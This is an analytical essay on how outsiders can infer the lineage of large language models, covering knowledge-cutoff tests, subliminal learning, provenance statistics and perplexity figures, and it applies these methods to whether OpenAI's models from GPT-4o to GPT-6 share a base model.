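| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 |

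The last three rows come from the live leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain. Its questions end in October 2025, so it can't date a model trained on newer text.

GPT-4o is the clearest case, averaging 1.46 on events before the drop and refusing 99 percent of questions about later ones. For Llama 3.1 and 3.3, the paper gives October 2023 as the likely cutoff, but its detailed results put the last drop of both 70-billion-parameter versions at 3 September. Both dates are earlier than the cutoff Meta gives. Some gap is normal because people keep writing about an event for months, and the training data of a model trained soon afterwards includes little of that text.

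This explanation is less convincing for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model whose detected drop is ten months before its declared cutoff. Its scores were low throughout and fell gradually, from 0.91 for January 2023 to 0.21 for December 2023. A changepoint algorithm assigns a date even to a gradual decline like this one, but that date means less than it does for GPT-4o.

Claude Sonnet 4's early drop is also doubtful evidence of when its pretraining ended. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its first pretraining may have ended in early 2023, with lighter updates afterwards. But seven other models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Moonshot, all have their first drop on 26 February 2023, a week after Claude's. Six companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. More likely, the questions get harder around then, or the web text all these companies use gets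 scarcer.

DeepSeek's R1-0528, V3-0324 and V3.1 all descend from V3's base, so they can be used to check the test. Their last drops agree to within three weeks, falling on 15 July, 1 July and 22 July 2024 respectively. However, V3-0324 has an extra drop in September 2023 that the other two lack, so the number of drops isn't a reliable record of how the base was trained. The test also doesn't detect the 839 billion tokens that DeepSeek added for V3.1. Matching cutoffs are weak evidence of shared weights, since Mistral Medium 3, from a different company, has its last drop on the same day as R1-0528.

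Post-training alone can change the result. Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B has only the February drop, and averages 0.18 for March 2023, compared with 0.93 for Meta's version. Model size also affects the result. Google declares the same cutoff for the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models, but the last drop comes in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller one. A variant of the test based on people's dates of death has the same weakness, since a model can refuse to answer or forget.

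### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a more direct test of the weights. Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model to prefer a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, then trained a student model on the numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal.

Their theorem, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, restate, concerns a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher moves slightly away from that starting point, and the student then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs. Under suitable conditions, the student's step points in the teacher's direction, whatever text it trains on. The simplest case is a student that minimises the squared difference between the two models' outputs:

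student's step · teacher's change = c × |J × teacher's change|² ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. J describes how the outputs on the training text respond to a small change in each weight, and c is a positive constant. Because a square can't be negative, the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's change. If the two models start from different weights, most of the difference between them is unrelated to the animal, and the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also applies only to small steps and gives no minimum size for the effect.

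In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect mostly vanished between different models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each picked up an animal preference from the other's numbers. Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI had said in an interview that the standard GPT-4.1 used an older pretrained model with new mid-training and post-training, but apparently did not name GPT-4o. The declared cutoffs would have suggested different base models, since *Agents of Discovery* (2025) gives June 2024 for GPT-4.1, eight months after GPT-4o's.

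Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that subliminal learning might require a shared starting point, but newer experiments contradict this. Tang and colleagues repeated the number experiment on many pairs of small open models, mainly Pythia models with 160 million parameters and OLMo models with 1 billion. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference. In the table, "initial weights" are the random weights before pretraining, and the last column covers only the runs that beat every control.

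| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same pretrained model | 97 percent | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47 percent | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19 percent | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same pretrained model | 86 percent | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37 percent | 2.1 points |
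| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48 percent | 3.4 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14 percent | 2.5 points |

Preferences can pass between unrelated models, but the effect is usually much stronger when teacher and student share the same pretrained weights. Still, the largest rise between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order was 61.1 points, well above the median for identical models. One strong result is therefore weak evidence that two models share a base, and an outsider would need to test several traits and include some unrelated pairs for comparison.

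The GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 result holds up reasonably well, partly because it worked with either model as the teacher. Tang and colleagues found that swapping teacher and student can greatly change the strength of the effect, even between models of the same size. But a contrast with GPT-4.1 mini and nano would be less informative than it looks, since those models presumably also differ in size. I would give the experiment and Pokrass's remark more weight together than either alone.

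Tang and colleagues also tested pairs of checkpoints from a single pretraining run and found that late checkpoints generally passed preferences to one another well. A base model with extended pretraining would therefore probably still pass the test against the original, so the test can help establish lineage but not whether a developer resumed pretraining.

A negative result is hard to interpret. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not transfer at all. The paper's explanation is that the student learns a direction in the network's internal activity, and the directions for these animals don't produce the preference even when researchers add them by hand. Part of each direction is specific to one model, which would explain why transfer between models is weaker.

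The result also depends on the training method. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its number sequences, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) likewise reports an average effect of 0.58 for a separately pretrained student and 0.53 for one that shared the teacher's base. It attributes this to similarities in how separately trained models represent tokens at their output. Only the version with number sequences looks useful for identifying a base, and outsiders can run it only if the developer lets them fine-tune the models.

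### Statistical tests of descent

Other tests need only ordinary prompts. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model descends from another by comparing the next token each produces after the same short, random prompts. Even unrelated models produce the same token fairly often, so the test also compares the suspected descendant with a set of unrelated control models. It reports descent only if the suspected descendant matches the candidate parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

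The test was run on more than 600 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. When it used 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 percent of the parents it named were correct (precision), and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models (recall). The true parent was the most similar model in 93 percent of cases on one benchmark and 89 percent on the other.

More prompts raised recall but lowered precision. Suppose a suspect agrees with the candidate on 43 percent of prompts and with the closest control on 40 percent. With 1,000 prompts, a gap that large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time, so the test would give no result. With 3,000 prompts, that probability falls below 1 percent, and the test would indicate descent if the other controls were well behind. But similar training text could just as well produce a three-point gap.

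The test also needs good controls. With only four random controls, precision fell to 55 percent on the benchmark of general-purpose models and below 10 percent on the more varied one. For a question like o1's ancestry, the best controls would be unrelated models trained on much the same text as GPT-4o, but outsiders don't have any. OpenAI's base models aren't available either, so outsiders have to compare two finished products that have each diverged from the base.

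The next-token test can fail when the two models receive prompts in different formats. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) ran it on 770 pairs of models, often comparing a base model given plain text with a chat model given its usual template. The test's AUC, the chance that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, was 0.556 overall, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.988 when both models received plain text.

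Stemma uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a suspect model derives from a source model. It selects 40 questions on which the source model confidently picks the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely picks that answer. It then counts how often the suspect gives the same answer as the source. In one example, the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B matched its base model on 39 of the 40 questions, while the unrelated Qwen3 1.7B matched on only 10. On 40 random questions, the gap was much smaller, at 32 to 21.

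Stemma's AUC on the 770 pairs was 0.967, and it detected 87.8 percent of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. At that rate, checking a suspect model against 100 unrelated models would produce about one false match on average. Stemma also requires the source model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, which developers of closed models provide only partly or not at all.

Even a good test may identify the right model family but pick the wrong model within it. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 possible relatives for five small models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. The documented base ranked first for one model and second for the other four, behind a close relative such as the chat version of the same base. This kind of error seems particularly likely for OpenAI's models, because several candidates may share a base.

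### Shared mistakes and favourite words

Related models also make similar mistakes. If two models give the same wrong year for a museum's opening, they are more likely to have a common origin than if both give the correct year, which they may have learned from the same page. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses shared errors to distinguish models that share weights from independent retrains, including for closed models. But two models could also share a mistake because they learned from the same faulty source or the same teacher model.

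Favourite words identify a product very well. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a smell" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Given a new set of answers, the method picks the model most likely to have produced them. Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight samples, another never did, and the count covers 20 possible answers. With Parikh's small allowance for unseen answers, a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1.

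A test using forty of a model's answers identified the exact model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent by chance. With ten answers, accuracy was 54.5 percent. A system prompt (hidden instructions placed before the user's message) lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. In an audit of 96 services that offered open models, 92 matched the model they claimed to run. One of the other four sold Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick.

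This accuracy is partly a drawback for finding a base, because a test that can separate two products with the same base must be picking up differences from post-training. Similar answers don't prove descent either, as Parikh cautions about Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which are each other's nearest match. Another service in the audit claimed to run Kimi K2.5 but matched its predecessor K2 better. Parikh found that its answers fit K2.5 with reasoning turned off, so even a change of settings can make a model look like a closely related one.

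### Tokenizers, prices and speed

Developers charge by the token, so a bill shows how many tokens a model's tokenizer splits a text into. The false Llama 4 Maverick was billed for the same number of tokens as Gemma 4 on every message. But the count can also include hidden instructions. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. Subtracting the count for a short message from the count for a long one removes any fixed addition.

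A different tokenizer is fairly good evidence of a new base, because changing the tokenizer means retraining at least the parts of the network that handle tokens. A shared tokenizer is only weak evidence of a shared base, since developers use the same tokenizer for many models. Even Pythia and OLMo, which come from different organisations, have similar tokenizers.

Rare tokens can add a little evidence about a model's base. A tokenizer may contain tokens that rarely occur in the training text, and a model may misread them or fail to repeat them. If two models fail on the same tokens, they probably share a tokenizer and perhaps some training text. Later training can remove the problem, so its absence is not informative.

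Estimates of a model's size from its price and speed are uncertain by at least a factor of two, according to Li. Li instead estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can state correctly, because each fact takes up some of its parameters and better training methods can't compress it much. On 93 open models, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, but the 90 percent interval extends roughly threefold in either direction. For mixture-of-experts models, the estimate tracks total parameters better than active ones, so an outsider using it to estimate GPT-4o's disputed compute would still have to guess what share of the network is active.

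None of these tests measures training compute directly, and those that compare two models work only while both are available. The table gives my reading of how much each test can show.

| Test | Same weights | Same training text | Same size | Common cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured cutoff | Very weak evidence | Some evidence, for recent text | No | Refusals, little text about recent events |
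| Subliminal learning from numbers | Good evidence if strong in both directions | Weak evidence | No | A trait that doesn't transfer, chance successes |
| Next-token agreement | Good evidence with good controls | Can mistake this for shared weights | No | Different prompt formats, poor controls |
| Stemma | Good evidence, but may pick a close relative | Not tested separately | No | No access to the source model's scores |
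| Shared wrong answers | Fairly good evidence | Some evidence | No | A common source or teacher |
| Favourite words | Weak for a base, strong for an exact product | Weak evidence | No | Post-training, hidden instructions |
| Tokenizer and rare tokens | Mainly evidence against, if they differ | Weak evidence | No | Reuse across unrelated bases |
| Number of obscure facts known | No | No | Within about a factor of three | Refusals |
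| Price and speed | No | No | Within a factor of two at best | Hardware, profit margins |

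## OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-6

OpenAI probably built nearly all of its main products until November 2025 on one base model, pretrained before May 2024. GPT-4.5 was the exception. The evidence comes from declared cutoffs, prices, measured knowledge and a few remarks by staff. It is harder to tell which base models OpenAI used after that. It probably introduced a new one in December 2025, and the evidence for another in spring 2026 is much clearer.

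| Model | Release | Declared cutoff | Price per million tokens, input / output | Best-supported view of the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | October 2023 | $2.50 / $10 | New |
| o1 | September 2024 (preview), December 2024 | October 2023 | $15 / $60 | GPT-4o's |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | October 2023 | $75 / $150 | New and much larger |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | June 2024 | $2 / $8 | GPT-4o's, with newer text added |
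| o3 | April 2025 | June 2024 | $10 / $40, later $2 / $8 | Probably the same as GPT-4.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | Probably GPT-4o's, with newer text added |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | Probably the same as GPT-5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | Probably new |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | GPT-5.2's with more training, or a newer one |
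| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | December 2025 | $5 / $30 | New and larger |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | – | New |

The cutoff for GPT-6 Astra comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, a page on the model by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The entry for GPT-5 is a simplification, since Wallstreetcn describes GPT-5 as a fast model and a slower reasoning model with a router that chooses between them, and the two may not share a base. The prices also need some care, because OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 percent within two months of its release, to exactly the price of GPT-4.1. The lower price fits a shared base, but comparing the two models' prices in April would have suggested that o3 was much larger.

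### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI has confirmed only a few entries in the last column. It presented GPT-4.5 as a new, larger pretraining effort. The evidence for GPT-4.1 is the 2025 podcast interview in which Michelle Pokrass of OpenAI called the standard-sized model a mid-train and "a freshness update", and said the mini and nano versions were new pretrains.

Pokrass didn't name the older model, but GPT-4o is the most likely candidate. GPT-4 Turbo cost nearly four times as much per output token as GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.5 was far too large. The subliminal-learning result also points to GPT-4o. Some forum participants later wrote that OpenAI had confirmed the link, which overstates what Pokrass said.

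According to a second-hand report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thinks of GPT-5.5, known internally as Spud, as a new pretrain. One forum participant found the words "I think of" suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had instead given an old base a pretraining-sized amount of reinforcement learning. For GPT-6 Astra, there is Aidan Clark's statement about a pretraining run on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without describing any of them.

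OpenAI has not publicly identified the bases of o1, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4.

### Predictions from cutoffs, prices and dates

In 2025, before GPT-5 came out, *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, tried to work out from public clues how the models were related. It assumed that a reasoning model is very unlikely to share a base with a model that has a different knowledge cutoff, and that models with similar prices are probably of similar size.

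The rules worked fairly well for o3, a name OpenAI used for two different models. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with very high scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, then released a model of that name in April 2025 with quite different scores. The organisation behind ARC-AGI confirmed that the two models were not the same. The December version had also used about 100 times as much compute per task, making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. AI Futures Project guessed that OpenAI had built the December model on GPT-4o and the April one on GPT-4.1, which had recently become available. It also considered GPT-4.5 as the base of the December model, but thought this less likely because OpenAI had had so little time to post-train such a large model.

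If GPT-4.1 is a refreshed GPT-4o, both versions of o3 come from the same original pretraining run. AI Futures Project treated GPT-4.1 as a separate base, but part of the disagreement is over what counts as separate, because it also said that a base with more pretraining on new data is effectively a new one. It also described GPT-4.1 as a cheaper model that OpenAI had pretrained separately, which is harder to reconcile with Pokrass's description, at least for the standard size.

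The group did worse on GPT-5. Its leading guess was that OpenAI would post-train GPT-4.5, or a new base model of about that size, using around 1e27 FLOP in total. It based this partly on the new generation of Nvidia chips that had been coming online since January. But GPT-5's input tokens cost a sixtieth as much as GPT-4.5's, and Epoch AI's median estimate of GPT-5's compute is a twentieth of the forecast. OpenAI had the chips for a larger model, but that turned out to be poor evidence that its next flagship would be larger.

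A 2025 LessWrong discussion considered whether GPT-5 used the same base model as GPT-4o. One participant put the chance at 4 to 5 percent, after first marking both "under 1 percent" and "10 percent", and said they had not thought about it for long. A proposed bet was on whether "reasonably credible evidence" would emerge that GPT-5 shared a substantial fraction of its training with GPT-4o.

Nesov also thought GPT-5 probably had a new base model. OpenAI had the money and chips to retrain a model of GPT-4o's size from scratch, and he thought better methods for shrinking the KV cache had probably made this worthwhile. The cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token, so shrinking it reduces the memory needed to process long texts. The release dates also support this view. GPT-4.1 came out 11 months after GPT-4o, and GPT-5 came out four months later, so even if GPT-4.1 reused the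 old base, OpenAI had more time to replace it before GPT-5.

Someone objected that some scores without reasoning looked suspiciously close. Nesov answered that this meant little, since a developer replacing a base model might train the new one just long enough to match the old one's performance. He also suggested that OpenAI might have quietly moved later versions of GPT-4o to GPT-4.1's base, in which case testing the 2025 GPT-4o would show nothing about the May 2024 release.

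These arguments were sensible, but they were mostly about what OpenAI could have done. Pokrass's remark probably deserved more weight than the extra four months because it was about what OpenAI had done, 11 months after GPT-4o.

### The SemiAnalysis claim

In a November 2025 article on Google's TPU chips, SemiAnalysis offered a reason OpenAI might have kept an old base for so long. Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run that was "broadly deployed for a new frontier model" since GPT-4o. Nesov's argument had assumed that OpenAI would succeed if it tried to replace the base.

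The claim is narrower than many people who repeated it seem to have noticed. It is consistent with GPT-4.5, a full-scale run that OpenAI released but never deployed widely. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service when it launched GPT-4.1. The claim is also consistent with small new pretrains such as GPT-4.1 mini, and perhaps with a new base of GPT-4o's size, depending on what "full-scale" means. So GPT-5 could have had a new base of modest size without making the claim false.

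Patel and colleagues gave no evidence for the claim in the freely available part of the article, where they used it to show how well Google's chips had done by comparison. SemiAnalysis has good industry contacts, and nothing OpenAI has published contradicts the claim. But it shouldn't count as confirmation of the forum's theories, because some of the forum's participants had read SemiAnalysis.

Later reports fit this account. According to Wallstreetcn, The Information reported on 2 December that OpenAI was developing a newly pretrained model called Garlic. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had reportedly told staff that the company had solved key problems in pretraining and that a smaller model could now hold knowledge that had previously required a larger one. OpenAI had also begun work on a bigger successor. In the summer of 2026, SemiAnalysis's *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*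 (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) reported that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining issues and was developing a much larger model, codenamed Doug.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 13 days after the SemiAnalysis article. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told reporters that the company had been building the model "for many months" (Fortune, 2025). A new base for GPT-5.2 would therefore not contradict the article, which was written before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the model.

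### Asking models when people died

The best public evidence about the whole line comes from a test that a LessWrong user called bhalstead ran in 2026. bhalstead asked each model to state from memory when each person on a list had died, then plotted the share of correct answers by month of death. bhalstead credited the idea to Daniel Paleka, who had made a similar plot in January of that year.

Text written before a death contains almost no information about it, so the model's score for each month depends on how much later text it learned from. Scores should fall gradually towards the end of the training data, for the same reason that measured cutoffs tend to come before declared ones.

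The useful feature for tracing a base is a dip in the middle. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text up to October 2023, then refreshes it with text mostly from the first half of 2024. The model should know a fair amount about deaths in mid-2023 and early 2024, but less about late 2023, which neither body of text covers well. A network pretrained from scratch on text up to mid-2024 should have no such gap. These scores are invented to show the patterns:

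| Model | Mid-2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base | 48 percent | 15 percent | 2 percent | 0 percent |
| Original base, refreshed | 44 percent | 20 percent | 36 percent | 4 percent |
| Refreshed base that declines to give half of its correct answers | 22 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent | 2 percent |
| New base | 44 percent | 42 percent | 36 percent | 4 percent |

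In the real results, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had the pattern of a refreshed base. Their accuracy dipped for deaths in late 2023, just after GPT-4o's declared cutoff, and recovered for those in the first half of 2024. Their curves otherwise resembled GPT-4o's. GPT-5.2 had no dip in late 2023, but it did worse than the others on deaths in 2022 and 2023. It did very badly on deaths between mid-2024 and mid-2025, with accuracy below 10 percent for about half a year of that period. GPT-5.5's curve differed from both patterns and suggested that its original pretraining text ended around the end of 2024, a year before its declared cutoff.

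A dip is more informative when the score is based on more people. With 100 deaths in a month and a true accuracy of 40 percent, the measured score has a standard error of about 5 points, so two models could differ by nearly 14 points that month by chance. Over six months, with 600 people, that difference shrinks to between 5 and 6 points. A sustained dip shared by three models is therefore much better evidence than any single peak.

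*LLMLagBench* partly supports this, since GPT-5's drops in June and October 2024 would fit a refresh that mainly covered the first half of that year. However, it found no separate drop for GPT-5 in late 2023, where the other test's results have their most informative feature. News events get far more coverage than most deaths, so a refresh might have filled that gap for questions about news but not for questions about deaths.

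### Objections to the test

The most common objection concerns refusals. Accuracy roughly halved between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and a critic thought OpenAI had simply trained the newer model to say "I don't know" more often, which post-training could do without changing the base model. A second plot, included in the reply, showed how often each model guessed and how often it said it didn't know. GPT-5.2's tendency to decline had not increased enough to explain such a large fall in accuracy.

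Refusals also affect the height of a curve more than its shape. If a model declines equally often for every month, the dip stays where it was, as in the third row of the invented table. The shape changes when a model declines more often for recent months. A model may also answer as if it were still mid-2024 and say that someone who died in 2025 is alive, even though it has learned the date of death. That could explain GPT-5.2's poor results for mid-2024 to mid-2025 without any problem in its training data, but it can't easily explain why the dip in late 2023 disappeared.

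Another critic thought GPT-4o and GPT-5 almost certainly had different bases, because GPT-4o handles audio and produces images natively while GPT-5 does not. The critic suggested GPT-4.1 as GPT-5's base. But GPT-4.1 also lacks GPT-4o's audio features, and Pokrass said it reused an older pretrained model. OpenAI may have left those abilities out of the later products, or branched GPT-4.1 from a checkpoint saved before it added them to GPT-4o. So "GPT-4o's base" might not mean the exact weights behind the finished GPT-4o.

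The most serious weakness is that two models trained the same way could produce the same curve without sharing weights. If OpenAI had trained another network from scratch on GPT-4o's old text and then applied the same refresh, the dip would appear in the same place. Comparing which people each model gets right would be a stronger test than comparing monthly averages, because the separately trained models in *PolyPythias* often disagreed on individual questions. Still, it's hard to see why OpenAI would pay for a new run in 2025 and leave out all the text from late 2023.

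Oddly, the older GPT-4 models generally beat the GPT-5 models on these questions. The result is probably weak evidence of the models' general ability, because developers have little reason to optimise for recall of obscure dates, and later training may have overwritten some of them.

Given this evidence, the 4 to 5 percent estimate looks too low, and the participant would probably have lost the bet on the proposed terms. Someone who started at 4.5 percent would need evidence 21 times as likely with a shared base as without one to reach 50 percent, and about 190 times as likely to reach 90 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent would need a factor of only nine to reach 90 percent. The curves and Pokrass's remark together might plausibly provide a factor of 20 or 50, but not obviously 190, so two careful people could still disagree about GPT-5 because they started with different estimates.

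### Which release brought the new base

GPT-5.2 is the first of these models that plausibly has a new base model. Its declared knowledge cutoff is 11 months later than GPT-5.1's, and its price is 40 percent higher. By then, OpenAI may also have had enough B200 servers to run a larger model for many users. Each B200 server has about 1,400 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 640 for the H100 servers that OpenAI had when it released GPT-4o. It would also have made sense for OpenAI to test a new architecture on a smaller model before training GPT-5.5.

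The forum participant who put this case called each of these arguments weak, and another objected that, according to leaks and general opinion, GPT-5.5 was the first truly new base since GPT-4o. The 31 August cutoff is weak evidence because it falls only 102 days before GPT-5.2's release, which is very little time to pretrain, post-train and test a large model. The date more likely reflects a late refresh, which an old base could also have had.

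A second refresh with plenty of text about late 2023 could explain the missing dip. If OpenAI replayed too little older text at the same time, the refresh might also have erased some of the model's knowledge of deaths from 2022 and 2023. A new base model is the simpler explanation, but I wouldn't put its probability much above 70 percent.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 have the same declared cutoff as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 costs more, but that could be because it accepts 1.05 million tokens of context instead of 400,000. Its death-date curve has a peak in early 2025 that GPT-5.3's lacks, so OpenAI probably at least repeated the mid-training. Some forum participants matched the models to leaked codenames. They took GPT-5.2 to be Shallotpeat, an earlier attempt at a new pretraining method, and GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 to be Garlic, the corrected version. Garlic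 was reportedly still in development nine days before GPT-5.2 came out, which supports the match, but the codenames could equally belong to test runs that OpenAI never released.

The case for a new base model is much stronger for GPT-5.5, which costs twice as much as GPT-5.4 and has a later cutoff and a different curve. The main alternative would be a post-trained GPT-4.5. But that model had probably finished its main training by September 2024, too early for its training data to include deaths at the end of the year, so OpenAI would also have had to train it further on newer data.

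Capability gains are a poor guide to which release changed the base model. GPT-5.2 was only slightly stronger than GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.4 was notably stronger than GPT-5.2. One explanation is that OpenAI releases each new base with just enough reinforcement learning to beat the previous model, then adds more in later versions. A change of base would then bring only a small improvement at first. OpenAI may do this deliberately to avoid sudden jumps in capability, or simply because it releases better models as often as possible.

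### OpenAI's measurements of its base models

The log-perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 bear on the bases directly. Raschka explains the calculation, in which each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the average is 0.34. If it had given the first token 0.8 instead, the average would be 0.18.

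Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the original post (Pachocki 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*) to encourage AI companies to adopt the measure as a basis for shared safety standards, rather than to study lineage. As a first step, he published OpenAI's own results, although they would help competitors see where the company stood. The results cover 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase.

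In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' log-perplexity. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Perplexity itself (e raised to the log-perplexity) falls by about 6 percent in three years at the first rate and by 11 percent in nine months at the second.

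In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. The chart would have a long flat stretch if OpenAI kept the same base from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, but it would look much the same if OpenAI had trained several new bases that were no better at predicting code. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are both on the flat stretch, even though they almost certainly have different bases.

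The chart is more informative about the later models. If GPT-5.3's base predicts code better than GPT-5.2's, OpenAI must have trained the base further or replaced it, even though the two models have the same cutoff. Either would fit the story of Garlic as a corrected version. GPT-5.2 may have had a new base that was hardly better than the old one, roughly as expected from a company still having trouble with pretraining.

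The measurements also have problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code equally well overall will have an 11 percent higher average loss per token. An uncorrected chart would then hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The held-out code sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact, partly because newer models train on more code.

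Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested whether the choice of code matters, using 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Log-perplexities on code, web pages and other text correlated strongly, so Ord's worry about code is probably minor, at least for open models. Among models whose bases predicted text equally well, scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 6.9 points per year of release date, about half the rate of the best open models. Post-training can evidently produce a lot of progress without a better base, which makes OpenAI's long reliance on one base easier to believe.

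None of the figures proves that any two products share a base. Two models with identical weights must get the same score on the same text, so a clear difference rules out an exact match. A similar score is weak evidence of a shared base, because thezvi also finds similar scores for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which almost certainly come from separate runs. To test whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 share a base, outsiders would need the losses on individual files, where a common origin should produce the same unusual errors.
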